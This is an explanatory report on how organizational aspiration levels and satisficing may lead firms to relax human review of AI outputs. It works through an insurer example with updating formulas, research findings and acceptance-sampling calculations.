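# How organizational aspiration levels shape when oversight of AI is relaxed

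## Aspiration levels, satisficing and the oversight of AI

Organizations that use AI systems usually have people check the output, and eventually someone has to decide how much checking is enough. Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to draft its decisions on small claims, and a claims handler reads every draft before it goes out. After six months, the handlers are correcting about two drafts in a hundred, and the reading takes up most of their day. The manager could keep the full review, have the handlers read one draft in ten, or let the system send its letters directly and look into complaints afterwards.

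A long line of research on organizations suggests that managers often judge results against an *aspiration level*, the level of performance on a goal that an organization treats as the line between success and failure. They look for what is wrong when results are below that level and turn to other things when results are above it. This is simpler than weighing the time it takes to read a draft against the harm that an unread mistake does. If the insurer's managers regard 98 percent accuracy as success, reaching 98 percent may affect how much they check more than any change in the risk does.

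### Satisficing

The idea of choosing by a "good enough" level comes from Herbert Simon. Economists had long pictured a decision maker who knows every option, works out where each would lead and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform, or even can perform, these computations when a choice is at all complex.

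In Simon's example, a person selling a house regards only offers of at least $15,000 as satisfactory. The seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, but offers may arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller therefore takes the first satisfactory offer. Simon later named this *satisficing*: accepting the first option that meets the aspiration level instead of searching for the best one. *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon's Nobel lecture (1978), traced the idea to the work of Kurt Lewin and other psychologists on aspiration levels.

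The 1955 paper derives the best possible answer to the seller's problem. On any given day, the ideal acceptance price equals the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today's offers and choosing ideally from then on. To calculate it, the seller needs virtually complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. A seller who lacks that information starts with a high price, watches what comes in, and adjusts. The insurer's manager is in much the same position. To find the best answer, she would need to know how often the AI system goes wrong on each kind of claim, what each kind of mistake costs, and how both will change with the next version. That information is much harder to get than "ninety-eight percent and few complaints."

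In this model, once an option counts as satisfactory, further information cannot improve the choice, because options are rated only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Simon considered this an advantage, since nobody has to estimate what it would take to get more information. But checking an AI system is a way of getting information, and a manager who sorts results only into "fine" and "not fine" has no reason to keep checking once they come out fine.

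Simon proposed that the aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Later researchers turned this idea into a formula for updating the level. A chooser who keeps failing to find a satisfactory option can also widen the search rather than lower the aspiration level. The insurer, for example, could accept more mistakes or look for a better system. Satisficing is not the same as carelessness. In his Nobel lecture, Simon allowed that choosing with an adapting aspiration level might even be equivalent, in the long run, to making the best choice, once the cost of searching is counted.

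### The firm as Cyert and March described it

Simon's house seller is one person with one goal. Richard Cyert, an economist, and James March, a political scientist, extended the idea to companies in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They were Simon's colleagues at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and the group is now called the Carnegie School. Augier (2009), in *Cyert March and the Carnegie School*, traces the school's background to the Ford Foundation's postwar effort to build a broad, interdisciplinary behavioral science.

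Cyert and March describe the firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and suppliers who want different things from it. The firm pursues several goals at once, which they named as production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. Each goal has its own aspiration level, which the firm may derive from its own past performance (a *historical aspiration*) or from the performance of comparable firms (a *social aspiration*).

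Simon had already written down a rule for a chooser with several goals. If V₁, V₂ and so on are the results on each goal, and k₁, k₂ and so on are the minimum acceptable results, an outcome is satisfactory only when

Vᵢ ≥ kᵢ for every goal i.

Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate and prestige can use this rule without deciding how much salary a pleasant climate is worth. A surplus on one goal does not make up for a shortfall on another. Cyert and March added that a firm seldom considers all its goals at once, but attends to them in turn as each becomes pressing. The sales department gets its way in one month and the production department in another, and the conflict between them can go unresolved for years.

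A goal becomes pressing when performance falls below the aspiration level. The people responsible for that goal then begin *problemistic search*, a search for solutions that stops when performance recovers. They look first near the problem and near what they already do, and look further away only if they find nothing suitable there. They consider possible solutions one at a time and take the first that promises to bring performance back above the aspiration level. Greve, in *Structuring the situation* (2023), a review of this research, notes that the solution is usually a change in behavior, such as reorganizing a routine, replacing people, or bringing in different technology, rather than greater effort. When performance is above the aspiration level, managers see no sufficient reason to search for improvements. Greve sees this as much of the benefit of having goals, because busy people can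 tell from them which parts of the organization need no decision today.

Cyert and March's idea of *slack* also bears on checking. Slack is the difference between a firm's resources and the payments it must make to keep its coalition together. Wages above what workers would accept are slack, and so are prices lower than customers would pay. Slack steadies the firm, which in a bad year can trim these extras before it cuts anything essential.

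The evidence for this account comes from well over 200 studies, by Greve's count, and most of them are about profitability, usually measured as return on assets. Researchers compare a firm's profitability with its aspiration level and look at what the firm does next, such as spending more on research, launching products or changing strategy. Fewer studies examine other goals, but some find that accidents lead to improved safety, and this work on safety is the closest to the oversight of AI.

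### What oversight is, and how organizations relax it

*Oversight* means people or organizations checking an AI system's outputs or actions, with the power to correct or stop them. By this definition, an employee who may read the insurer's letters but cannot hold one back does not provide oversight.

An organization relaxes oversight when its people review a smaller share of the outputs, review them later or less thoroughly, or let the system act without approval. The simplest way is to review a smaller sample, but this lets more mistakes through and makes the error rate harder to estimate. If one draft in a hundred is wrong, a random sample of 100 drafts has about a 37 percent chance of containing no mistakes. Review after the fact can cover every output, but it comes too late to stop a mistake, which matters much more for a payment that nobody can recover than for a clumsy sentence. With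 automatic approval, the system acts on its own, and a person looks at a case only when a rule or a complaint brings it up.

An insurer can relax oversight of its AI system without reviewing a smaller share of the system's drafts. It can assign the reviews to junior staff who do not know the policy wording well, or shorten the testing of each new version before release. A researcher who measured only the share of drafts reviewed would miss both changes.

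### Which goal has the firm met?

A manager who says the AI system is "doing well" could have any of several goals in mind. One is accuracy, the share of outputs that are right. Another is the incident record, the number of outputs that have led to a complaint, a loss or an injury. A third is whatever the firm bought the system for, often speed or a lower cost per claim, and a fourth is the firm's profit, which that is meant to increase.

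A firm can meet its aspiration level on one of these measures and fall well short on another. A system may be right on 99 claims in 100 and wrong on the largest claim of the year. A year without recorded incidents may result from good work, from luck, or from nobody having looked. A firm can also process claims quickly and make a healthy profit with almost any error rate.

A firm may also measure a different goal from the one it cares about. Greve observes that putting a number on a goal typically narrows attention from the broad goal the organization intended to the narrow one it can count. The insurer wants sound decisions, but the share of drafts that handlers leave unchanged is easier to count. That share rises when the system improves, but also when tired handlers stop reading closely. The firm could then reach its aspiration level for accuracy because oversight had already slackened.

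Shortfalls on different goals should also push oversight in different directions. We would expect more checking when accuracy falls below its aspiration level, but perhaps less when speed or profit does, since reviewers' hours are easy to cut and can look like slack to a finance department. This second possibility deserves to be taken seriously because Greve finds strong support for the view that profitability acts as a "master switch" that sets off changes across many of a firm's activities. A profitable year might pay for more reviewers, while an accurate system makes the existing ones seem unnecessary, so the claim that success leads to less oversight is too vague to test until someone names the goal.

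Which goal managers attend to depends partly on their role. In the mid-1930s Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. The heads of both agencies seemed to agree on the program's aims, but they continually argued over how to divide money between maintenance and play supervision. Neither could work out what another dollar would achieve in either use. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green place in a gray city, while the recreation administrator saw it as somewhere children could play with adult guidance. Each judged spending by the part of the goal he could see. Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, later found that sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem in the same business case where manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. A meeting about the insurer's AI system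 might divide in the same way, with the head of operations focusing on the queue of unread drafts and the head of compliance on the mistakes.

### The hypothesis in a form that could fail

The central hypothesis is that scrutiny falls when performance crosses the aspiration level, and falls by more than the change in actual risk warrants. Let S be the share of outputs that people check, and W the share that the risk would justify checking. Comparing a point just below the aspiration level with a point just above it, the hypothesis is that

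S(below) − S(above) > W(below) − W(above).

Suppose, for illustration, that reading a draft costs $2, a wrong letter does $200 of harm, and a reader catches every mistake. Reading then pays for itself whenever more than 1 percent of drafts are wrong. If accuracy rises from 97.9 to 98.1 percent, crossing the manager's threshold of 98 percent, the expected harm from an unread draft falls from $4.20 to $3.80. That is still nearly twice the cost of reading it, so the manager has no reason to change the amount of checking. If the manager goes from reading every draft to reading one in ten, about 17 wrong letters will go out per thousand drafts, up from none.

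A sudden drop in checking would not be enough to confirm the hypothesis, because a manager who weighed costs perfectly might also stop reading all at once on reaching a threshold, which is 1 percent in this example. But that threshold depends on the cost of reading and the harm from mistakes, whereas an aspiration level depends on the firm's own past and its peers. A better test would compare firms with the same error rate, stakes and costs but different aspiration levels, for example because one has worse-performing competitors. Under the hypothesis, that firm should check less. If it checks just as much, or if checking in all the firms follows the estimated risk, that would count against the hypothesis. A slow decline with no clear break would also fit it poorly. That pattern would look more like normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety standard because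 earlier ones did no visible harm.

### How far the theory stretches

Cyert and March built their theory to explain when firms search for solutions and change what they do. Extending it to the oversight of AI needs justification because the theory, read strictly, implies that a firm above its aspiration level keeps its practices as they are. An insurer that reads every AI draft and is satisfied with the accuracy would therefore keep reading them all.

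Satisfactory accuracy could lead to less checking in two ways. Checking may itself be a kind of search for problems, which people keep up only while they think there is a problem to find. Or the pressure may come from another goal. When accuracy meets its aspiration level but processing time does not, people stop attending to accuracy and look for ways to save time. They start looking close to the problem, where they are likely to notice the pile of drafts waiting for review. The second explanation uses only ideas already in Cyert and March. It also gives a more specific prediction, that checking falls most where accuracy is satisfactory but speed or cost is not.

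Oversight also differs from the theory's usual subjects, such as profit, because much of the evidence about an AI system's performance comes from checking its work. A firm's accountants go on reporting profit whether or not managers are searching for ways to raise it, so a later shortfall will show up. An insurer that reads only one AI draft in ten learns more slowly that accuracy has slipped, and may get the signal that should restart its search late or not at all.

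It is also unclear whose aspiration level matters. A board may decide to check the AI less, or a single handler may, and Greve writes that there is little evidence that employees satisfice on goals their organizations assign to them.

No known study measures both an organization's aspiration level and its oversight of AI. The direct evidence on AI comes from experiments in which people check an accurate system's answers, from usage data and interviews about how people review AI at work, and from case reports of organizations that loosened or tightened their controls. This evidence can show how closely people check AI, but seldom what level of performance their employer regarded as success. Records from airlines, railroads and other industries come closer to showing that level, but they cover oversight of things other than AI.

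## How an aspiration level is set, cleared and revised

People tend to judge what is good enough by what they are used to. When the insurer first installs its AI system, its managers may be pleased with 95 percent accuracy. After a year at 98 percent, they would probably see 95 percent as a failure, although a wrong letter does no more harm than before. Predicting when they will relax oversight therefore requires knowing both how accurate the system is and how accurate they have come to expect it to be.

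### The updating rule

Researchers usually describe this change in expectations with a short formula:

A(t+1) = αA(t) + (1 − α)P(t)

Here A(t) is the aspiration level in period t, which may be a month or a year, and P(t) is performance in that period. A(t+1) is the level by which the organization judges the next period. The weight α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the share of the old level that carries over. The level never changes if α is 1, and A(t+1) equals P(t) if α is 0.

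Rearranging the formula gives A(t+1) = A(t) + (1 − α)[P(t) − A(t)], so each period the aspiration level moves part of the way toward actual performance. With α at 0.6, it moves 40 percent of the way. The latest result then makes up 40 percent of the new level, the result before it 24 percent, the one before that about 14 percent, and earlier results progressively less. After ten periods, the original level makes up less than 1 percent of the current one.

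This formula gives the historical aspiration. For the social aspiration, researchers often take the average performance of the other firms in the industry. With N firms in all,

C(t) = (sum of the other firms' performance in period t) / (N − 1)

Cyert and March put the two comparisons into one rule:

A(t+1) = a₁A(t) + a₂P(t) + a₃C(t), where a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

If peers get no weight, this equation reduces to the first formula, with a₁ as α. According to *A comparison of alternative measures of organizational aspirations* (Bromiley and Harris, 2014), almost all empirical work on aspiration levels is presented as building on the equation, though studies differ a good deal in how they use it.

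### Seven periods of review

Suppose the insurer starts with an aspiration level of 95 percent accuracy and an α of 0.6. Its handlers review every draft after a period in which accuracy was below the aspiration level, and one draft in five after a period in which it was at or above that level.

| Period | Measured accuracy (%) | Aspiration level (%) | Review that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 95.0 | every draft |
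| 2 | 96 | 94.2 | one in five |
| 3 | 97 | 94.9 | one in five |
| 4 | 97 | 95.8 | one in five |
| 5 | 97 | 96.3 | one in five |
| 6 | 90 | 96.6 | every draft |
| 7 | 94 | 93.9 | one in five |

When accuracy drops to 90 percent in period 6, the insurer returns to full review, but the drop also lowers the aspiration level to 0.6 × 96.55 + 0.4 × 90, or about 93.9 percent. In period 7, accuracy recovers only to 94 percent, which would have fallen short of the aspiration level in period 1. It now exceeds the level by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the insurer goes back to reading one draft in five.

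If accuracy stays at 94 percent, 60 drafts in every thousand are wrong. The handlers catch about 12 of them, and 48 wrong letters go out. At the costs assumed earlier, $2 to read a draft and $200 of harm from a wrong letter, full review would have been worth paying for in all seven periods.

The outcome depends on α. With α at 0.3, the level after the failure is 92.1 percent, and 94 percent clears it easily. With α at 0.8, the level is 94.7 percent, so 94 percent falls short and full review continues. An organization that updates slowly (high α) keeps its old standard for longer after a failure and is also slower to raise it when performance improves.

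Under this rule a failure lowers the standard, because every result counts as information about what is normal. Managers can instead raise the standard, taking the failure as a sign that the old one was too lax. If the insurer had responded to period 6 by setting the level at 98 percent, the 94 percent that followed would have been four points short.

Averaging cannot produce such a deliberate reset. A weighted average lies between the numbers that go into it, so after a failure the new level cannot exceed both the old level and the peers' results. If an organization's standard rises above both, somebody has decided to raise it. Researchers can use this to tell a reset from ordinary updating, provided they can observe the standard directly.

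### When the error count depends on the checking

In the example, the insurer measures accuracy as the share of *reviewed* drafts that are right. Many managers would find it more natural to count the errors their staff found each month, but that count changes with the amount of checking.

If 30 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and reviewers catch every error in the drafts they read, full review finds 30 errors and reviewing one draft in five finds about 6. A manager who looks only at the number of errors found sees an 80 percent improvement, even though the AI system has not changed.

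Dividing the errors found by the number of drafts reviewed removes the illusion, since 30 in 1,000 and 6 in 200 are both 3 percent. But the estimate from 200 drafts is much less precise. A random sample of 200 from this batch will usually contain between 2 and 10 errors, so the manager's estimate could be from 1 to 5 percent. Factories that inspect samples of their output account for this imprecision when they choose the sample size.

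Relying on the raw count also delays the return to full review. Suppose the manager accepts up to 30 errors found per month. Under one-in-five review, the count passes 30 only when more than 150 of the 1,000 drafts are wrong, so accuracy could fall from 97 to 85 percent without triggering a response. If the manager restores full review for some other reason while accuracy is still 97 percent, the count jumps from 6 to 30, and the system seems to have become five times worse.

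### Do organizations revise their levels this way?

The earliest tests took place in the laboratory. In *Aspiration Level Adaptation*, Lant (1992) studied groups that played the top management teams of simulated companies and set goals over several rounds. The results supported the gap form of the rule, in which the new aspiration level depends on the old one and on how far performance was from it.

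Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002), in *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, studied the budget targets of bank branches at a real company. As in the laboratory, the targets rose with the previous target and with the amount by which a branch had beaten it. The difference between a branch's performance and that of comparable branches had a negative effect on its target, so a branch that was ahead of its peers got a lower target than its own record would suggest.

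The negative sign may look odd, but it follows from Cyert and March's equation, which one can rewrite as

A(t+1) = A(t) + (a₂ + a₃)[P(t) − A(t)] − a₃[P(t) − C(t)]

The last term moves a branch's aspiration level toward its peers' results, lowering it if the branch is ahead and raising it if the branch is behind. Mezias and colleagues interpret this as managers trying to narrow the differences between similar units. If the insurer's head office did the same with its regional offices, it would demand relatively little further improvement from the office whose AI system worked best.

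A budget target from head office may count as a branch's aspiration even if the branch doesn't share it. Bromiley and Harris argue that an organization's target, unlike a person's, can work without anyone believing in it. A manager may think a budget is misguided and still be under pressure to meet it.

Most researchers have no record of the target and must calculate it. In *Less Likely to Fail*, a study of Japanese shipbuilders, Audia and Greve (2006) tried different values of α and kept those that best fit the firms' later behavior. The best values were 0.1 for return on equity, 0.2 for return on sales and 0.3 for return on assets, so last year's result made up 70 to 90 percent of the level. By contrast, Greve's *Sticky aspirations* found that most radio stations adjusted their levels slowly, and more slowly still in competitive markets. In the paper's simulation, slow adjusters also performed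 better, whether conditions were stable or not.

So α seems to vary with the business. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, studied this variation using the sales targets on which American public companies based managers' pay between 2006 and 2016. These targets are a direct measure of aspiration levels, and Luo and Shinkle knew of only eight earlier published studies that had one. Companies in unstable or complex industries gave more weight to recent performance and less to the old target, which means they had a lower α.

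If the same holds for AI systems, which suppliers often replace, organizations will tend to judge them by their latest results. A standard based on recent results falls quickly after a failure. But sales targets are very different from error rates, and a company has reasons to keep a safety standard steady that do not apply to a sales forecast.

### When the past and the peers disagree

In period 7 the insurer's AI system cleared its historical aspiration of 93.9 percent, but the result may still count as a failure if other insurers' systems averaged 96 percent. Bromiley and Harris compare three ways to judge such a result.

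The approach closest to Cyert and March is a weighted average of peers' performance and the organization's own past performance. In one study, Greve estimated that peers had a weight of 80 percent. With that weight, the insurer's aspiration level would be 0.8 × 96 + 0.2 × 93.9, or about 95.6 percent, and the system would fall short of it. The model also implies that a firm that always does better than its industry would aspire to do worse than it already does, which Bromiley and Harris find implausible.

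Another possibility is that a firm switches its attention between the industry average and its own past. A firm below the average tries to reach it, and a firm above the average tries to beat its own past performance, usually by 5 percent. Under this model, too, the insurer has failed, because it is below the average of 96. The 5 percent rule suits profits better than accuracy, because a system at 97 percent would have to reach 101.85 percent. A version for AI would have to use error rates instead, for example by requiring 5 percent fewer errors.

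The remaining model keeps the two comparisons separate, so the insurer is slightly above one level and two points below the other. The theory does not yet clearly explain what managers do in this case. They might search for solutions because one comparison is bad, or relax because the other is good.

Bromiley and Harris tested the three models on companies' research spending, the uncertainty of their future earnings, and whether they had misrepresented their accounts. The separate-comparisons and switching models both fit much better than the weighted-average model, and separate comparisons fit moderately better than switching. However, the best-fitting model does not explain the mixed case.

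The weight on peers also depended on the behavior being explained. In the weighted-average model, the best weight was 0.6 for research spending and 0.1 for misrepresentation. Nobody has estimated the weight for decisions about AI oversight, and there is little reason to use either figure for them.

Whether an organization responds to its peers' results may depend on how similar those peers are to it. Audia and Greve found that shipbuilders deciding whether to expand responded to their own past performance but showed no significant response to their peers' results, whereas comparison with peers had strong effects in radio. They suggest that shipyards differ too much from one another for such comparisons to be useful. By that logic, insurers that use similar AI systems for similar claims would compare error rates if they could, but annual reports usually omit those rates even though they often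 include profits.

### Above the level, below it and close to failure

Greve's 1998 study of radio stations is one of the foundations of modern research on performance feedback. According to INSEAD's *Performance is Not a Predictor of Change* (2020), Greve had collected data on market share and format changes for an unrelated dissertation, and noticed in 1993 that the data could link performance to organizational change. Changing format, such as from country music to news, is risky because the station may lose its existing listeners.

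Greve compared each station's performance with a weighted average of its own past performance and with the current performance of its industry. Stations took more risk as their performance declined, which fits the theory. But a decline raised risk-taking less in stations below their aspiration level than in stations above it.

This finding is about how much behavior changes with each further point of performance (the slope). The oversight hypothesis instead predicts a sudden drop in checking at the aspiration level. Many studies, including the one on shipbuilders, use a statistical model in which the slope can change at the aspiration level but behavior cannot jump there. Bromiley and Harris do allow for a jump when they keep the two comparisons separate. A change in slope supports the idea that managers pay attention to the aspiration level, but it does not show that checking drops suddenly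 there.

James March and Zur Shapira proposed that managers attend to two reference points, which could explain why organizations respond less when they are doing badly. One is the aspiration level, and the other is the *survival point*, the level of performance so low that the organization fails. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take risks to close a shortfall. Those who focus on the survival point see the same shortfall as a step toward failure and avoid anything that could make it worse.

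Audia and Greve tested this idea on 11 shipbuilders listed on the stock market between 1974 and 1995. They reasoned that a large firm's managers will focus on the aspiration level because the firm can survive many bad years, whereas a small firm is much closer to its survival point. The firms ranged in size from 538 employees to 78,104 at Mitsubishi. Expanding a shipyard is risky because the machinery is specialized and demand for ships fluctuates.

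As return on equity fell further below the historical aspiration, the small firms invested less in machinery and the large ones invested more. When the researchers instead used return on assets to explain overall factory expansion, small firms again expanded less, but large firms showed no clear response. Eleven firms is a small sample, although the researchers observed them for many years. In an experiment, the first of four randomized studies in *Aspirations or survival*, people focused on the aspiration level were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than when they were above it.

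This is harder to apply to oversight, because reviewing AI output both costs money and reduces risk. An insurer that fears bankruptcy might cut reviewers to save cash, while one that fears losing its license might hire more. The predictions differ because the first insurer's survival point is defined by money and the second's by the regulator's trust.

A minimum that an organization refuses to go below can also keep it from a better arrangement. Zeijen, Romagnoli and Marengo (2025), in *Signposts for Problemistic Search*, simulated firms that look for better strategies through small changes. A firm might aim for the top 10 percent and reject any change that would put it in the bottom 15 percent, even temporarily. The aspiration level mattered more in the short run, but the lower limit mattered more in the long run because firms with a strict one could get stuck with a mediocre strategy. The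 paper gives the example of BlackBerry's maker, which added an app store and a clickable screen but would not give up its keyboard. An insurer might get stuck in the same way if it would not accept several slow months while it retrained its handlers to review AI drafts.

Field studies like those on radio stations and shipbuilders infer from firms' behavior that the firms have an aspiration level, and this inference can be wrong. *Rationalizing Organizational Change* simulated agents that had no aspiration level and chose the strategy they expected to perform best. Standard tests were still very likely to identify them as satisficers. Likewise, an insurer that reviews its AI system less after a run of good results could be satisficing, or it could have learned that the system is reliable.

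### Choosing a flattering standard

Research on *self-enhancement*, the wish to see oneself in a good light, suggests that managers often do not take the measure and the comparison as given, although the discussion so far has assumed that they do.

*Reluctant to change* (Audia and Brion, 2006) begins with a 2004 television interview with Michael Eisner, Disney's chief executive. Disney's stock price was falling, its board was unhappy and it faced a takeover threat. The interviewer asked why the company should not replace its leadership, as it had in 1984. Eisner replied that Disney's position had "never been stronger," pointing to its theme parks, sports network and cash flow.

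Audia and Brion compare two competing predictions. Under Cyert and March's theory, managers attend to the most important goal until they meet it, then turn to less important goals that they are missing. Under self-enhancement, managers stay with the most important goal while it makes them look good and shift their emphasis to something else if it makes them look bad.

An experiment and a field study both favored self-enhancement as the explanation. Decision makers gave weight to a secondary measure only when it was high and the primary measure was low, and they then saw less need for change. For example, if accuracy is the insurer's primary goal and has dropped, a manager may start pointing to how quickly customers now get their letters.

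The result also counts against the idea that managers with satisfactory accuracy cut review to gain speed. In Audia and Brion's studies, managers doing well on the primary measure did not respond much to a poor secondary one. Self-enhancement may therefore better explain why managers fail to tighten review after bad results than why they loosen it after good ones. This objection would be weaker if the insurer's managers considered speed and accuracy equally important, a case the studies did not test.

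Managers can be just as selective about which peers they compare themselves with. *Self-Assessment, Self-Enhancement, and the Choice of Comparison Organizations for Evaluating Organizational Performance* (Audia, Brion and Greve, 2015) reports experiments in which participants who learned that their performance was low more often chose comparison companies that were weaker and less similar to their own. Those who made such comparisons were less likely to perceive a failure or make changes. A summary by the business school IESE adds that these participants were still a minority, and that nobody had asked them to report their evaluations to an audience, so they were apparently reassuring themselves.

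Alexander Jordan and Pino Audia extended the argument in 2012 to the aspiration level, which managers can lower to avoid blame and get a favorable evaluation. This seriously weakens the updating rule as a description of what managers think. A researcher who compares the insurer with the industry average may record a failure to which its managers did not respond. The managers may have compared the insurer with two struggling competitors and seen a success.

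The more goals an organization has, the easier it is to find one that makes its performance look like a success. Audia told the Tuck School of Business, in *The Self-Enhancement Bias and Why We Should Expect Rigidity After Failure*, that the people directly at fault sometimes do not see a failure where a neutral observer would. An AI system that produces figures for accuracy, speed, cost, complaints and customer satisfaction will nearly always be doing well on at least one of them. An organization could limit its freedom to pick a favorable figure by naming the measure and the comparison group before the results come in.

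Managers also have more practical reasons to influence their targets. In *Setting the Bar*, Keum and Eggers (2018) point out that a target has two uses. People above or outside the organization judge managers by whether they meet it, which gives managers a reason to set it low. But investors and senior executives also use it to decide who gets money, which gives managers a reason to set it high.

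Keum and Eggers studied the annual earnings forecasts that companies give investors. Companies with more debt, and therefore more need to impress lenders, made more ambitious forecasts. Those with many small and short-term institutional shareholders, who make missing a target more damaging, made more cautious ones. Companies with large institutional shareholders made more ambitious forecasts, probably because these shareholders put less weight on short-term results.

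The team that runs the insurer's AI system could face both pressures. It might promise 99 percent accuracy to get its budget approved, then argue for a target of 95 percent once the system is running and the team's bonuses depend on the target. If the target also determines how many drafts people review, lowering it would reduce scrutiny as well as make the bonuses easier to earn. Having someone outside the team set the threshold for review would help.

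### Standards based on rank

Some organizations aim to be among the best rather than to reach a particular figure. In *Absolute, average-based, and rank-based aspirations*, Denrell, Zeijen and colleagues (2025) ask how demanding such a standard should be. In their model, many people in a firm each choose an option whose value lies between 0 and 1. A person whose result is below the aspiration level switches to a new, randomly chosen option, and everyone else keeps the option they have. In each period, every option has a probability q of changing its value, so q measures how unstable conditions are.

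If everyone has the same fixed target, the target that gives the best average result in the long run is

c* = 1 / (1 + √q)

When values seldom change, with q at 0.01, the best target is about 0.91. With q at 0.25, it falls to about 0.67, because a long search for an excellent option is wasted if the option will soon change. If people instead aim to do better than a certain share of their colleagues, the best share is

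w* = 1 − 1 / (1 + √q)

This goes the other way, rising from about 9 percent when q is 0.01 to 33 percent when q is 0.25. With a rank-based target, some people must always miss it, however well everyone is doing. In stable conditions most people have already found something good, and a demanding rank would make many of them give it up. A target based on the average is the simplest, since aiming to be at least average is best for any value of q. All three kinds of target lead to the same average performance when the firm sets each at its best level.

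There are two reasons to be careful about using these formulas to set a target for an AI system. People in the model always know their own results, while an insurer has to pay to find out how many drafts are wrong. The model also describes when people try something new, which is a different decision from when to stop checking.

Still, the choice between fixed and relative targets matters for oversight, especially where organizations buy AI from the same few suppliers. Suppose a new version lowers the accuracy of every insurer's system from 97 to 94 percent. The industry average also falls by three points, so no insurer falls behind the others. An insurer that compared its accuracy with its own past would see a three-point shortfall at first. With α at 0.6, that shortfall would shrink to less than half a point after four periods, even if accuracy stayed at 94 percent. Against a fixed target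 of 97 percent, it would remain three points.

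## Other explanations for relaxing oversight after success

Suppose the insurer's handlers go from reading every draft to reading one in ten after a year of good results. Satisficing would lead to this, but so could several other things. The managers may have worked out that a sample is now enough. The handlers may have stopped reading carefully because they gain nothing from doing so. Or people may have skipped some reviews in a busy month, seen no harm, and come to regard skipping them as normal.

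The explanation matters because a company may need to change how it pays or tests handlers who have stopped paying attention, but it has nothing to fix if it samples for good reasons.

### When checking less is the right decision

Factories had to decide how much to inspect long before AI. In 1943 Harold Dodge, a quality engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proposed a plan for items coming off a production line. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes how inspectors start by checking every item until *i* items in a row pass, then check only a random fraction *f*. As soon as they find a defect, they go back to checking everything.

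To see how much work this saves, suppose that every item has the same probability *p* of being defective, whatever happened to the items before it. Full checking then lasts for an average of

u = [1 − (1−p)^i] / [p(1−p)^i]

items. Sampling lasts for an average of v = 1/(fp) items, because inspectors look at a fraction f of the items and a fraction p of those are defective. Over one full cycle they check u + fv items out of u + v. The long-run share inspected is therefore

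F = f / (f + (1−f)(1−p)^i)

If the insurer sets i at 100 and f at 10 percent, and 1 percent of drafts are wrong, full review lasts for about 173 drafts and sampling for about 1,000. The handlers read 273 of these 1,173 drafts, so F is about 23 percent. If they correct every mistake they find, the share of letters sent with a mistake is p(1−F), or about 0.77 percent.

| Drafts that are wrong (%) | Drafts read (%) | Letters sent out wrong (%) |
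|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 23 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 46 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.25 |

The last column peaks at about 1.1 percent. If the AI system errs more often than it does at that peak, the handlers spend so much time on full review that they catch most of its mistakes. The insurer can therefore keep wrong letters below about 1.1 percent in the long run without knowing how often the system errs.

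A manager who follows this plan cuts review by 90 percent after 100 clean drafts in a row and restores it after one mistake. From outside, this looks much like satisficing, but the manager chose i and f to limit harm rather than taking them from the company's past results or its competitors'. Staged plans for AI can work similarly, as in Utah, where doctors review an AI system's prescriptions less closely as cases accumulate.

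Later versions of Dodge's plan, which Hryniewicz also reviews, make the comparison even harder. In one, inspectors who find a defect while sampling return to full checking only if they find another soon afterwards. In another, they sample less and less as the clean record grows. A plan by Yuri Belyaev requires a longer clean run before switching to sampling if inspectors find a defect during full checking. Inspectors could therefore respond mildly to one failure without being complacent, or apply a stricter standard afterwards without having reset an aspiration level.

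### How much a clean record proves

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent drafts contain no mistakes is (1−p)^n. A cautious manager can ask how high p could be before a clean run would be a rare piece of luck, with a chance of only 5 percent:

(1−p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1−p) is close to −p, so p, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

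After 250 clean drafts, the upper bound on the error rate is about 1.2 percent. If reading a draft costs $2 and a wrong letter does $200 of harm, as assumed earlier, reading is worth the cost when the error rate is above 1 percent. The manager would need about 300 clean drafts to be confident that the rate is below that level. A run of 100 clean drafts rules out only error rates above about 3 percent, so Dodge's plan depends heavily on the sampling that follows.

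Rare but serious mistakes are much harder to rule out. If one kind of mistake costs $200,000, reading every draft pays for itself whenever more than one in 100,000 contains it. Ruling out a rate that high takes 300,000 drafts without the mistake, or more than eight years at 3,000 a month. A manager who stops full review after a good first year cannot be relying on such evidence.

### Where AI breaks the assumptions

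Both calculations assume that the error rate is constant and that mistakes are independent. Engineers call such a process "in statistical control" (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959, *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*). But an AI system's error rate can change overnight when the supplier releases a new version, or when a storm brings in claims unlike those the system has handled before.

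The American military standard *MIL-STD-1916* allows inspectors to check a sample instead of every unit only when all the units have the same configuration and are produced under stable conditions. If either condition fails, or if production stops for more than three operating days, inspectors return to checking every unit. An insurer following the same rule would return to full review with each new version of its AI system, however well the old version had performed.

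Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that Dodge's plan still limits the share of defects when the error rate is unstable, but the limit is higher. Hryniewicz gives it as (1−f)/(1+if), which is about 8.2 percent for the insurer instead of 1.1 percent. In the worst case, the AI system makes no mistakes for 100 drafts and then gets every draft wrong once sampling begins. The handlers find a mistake at the tenth draft on average, after nine wrong letters have gone out, so about 9 in 110 letters, or 8.2 percent, are wrong.

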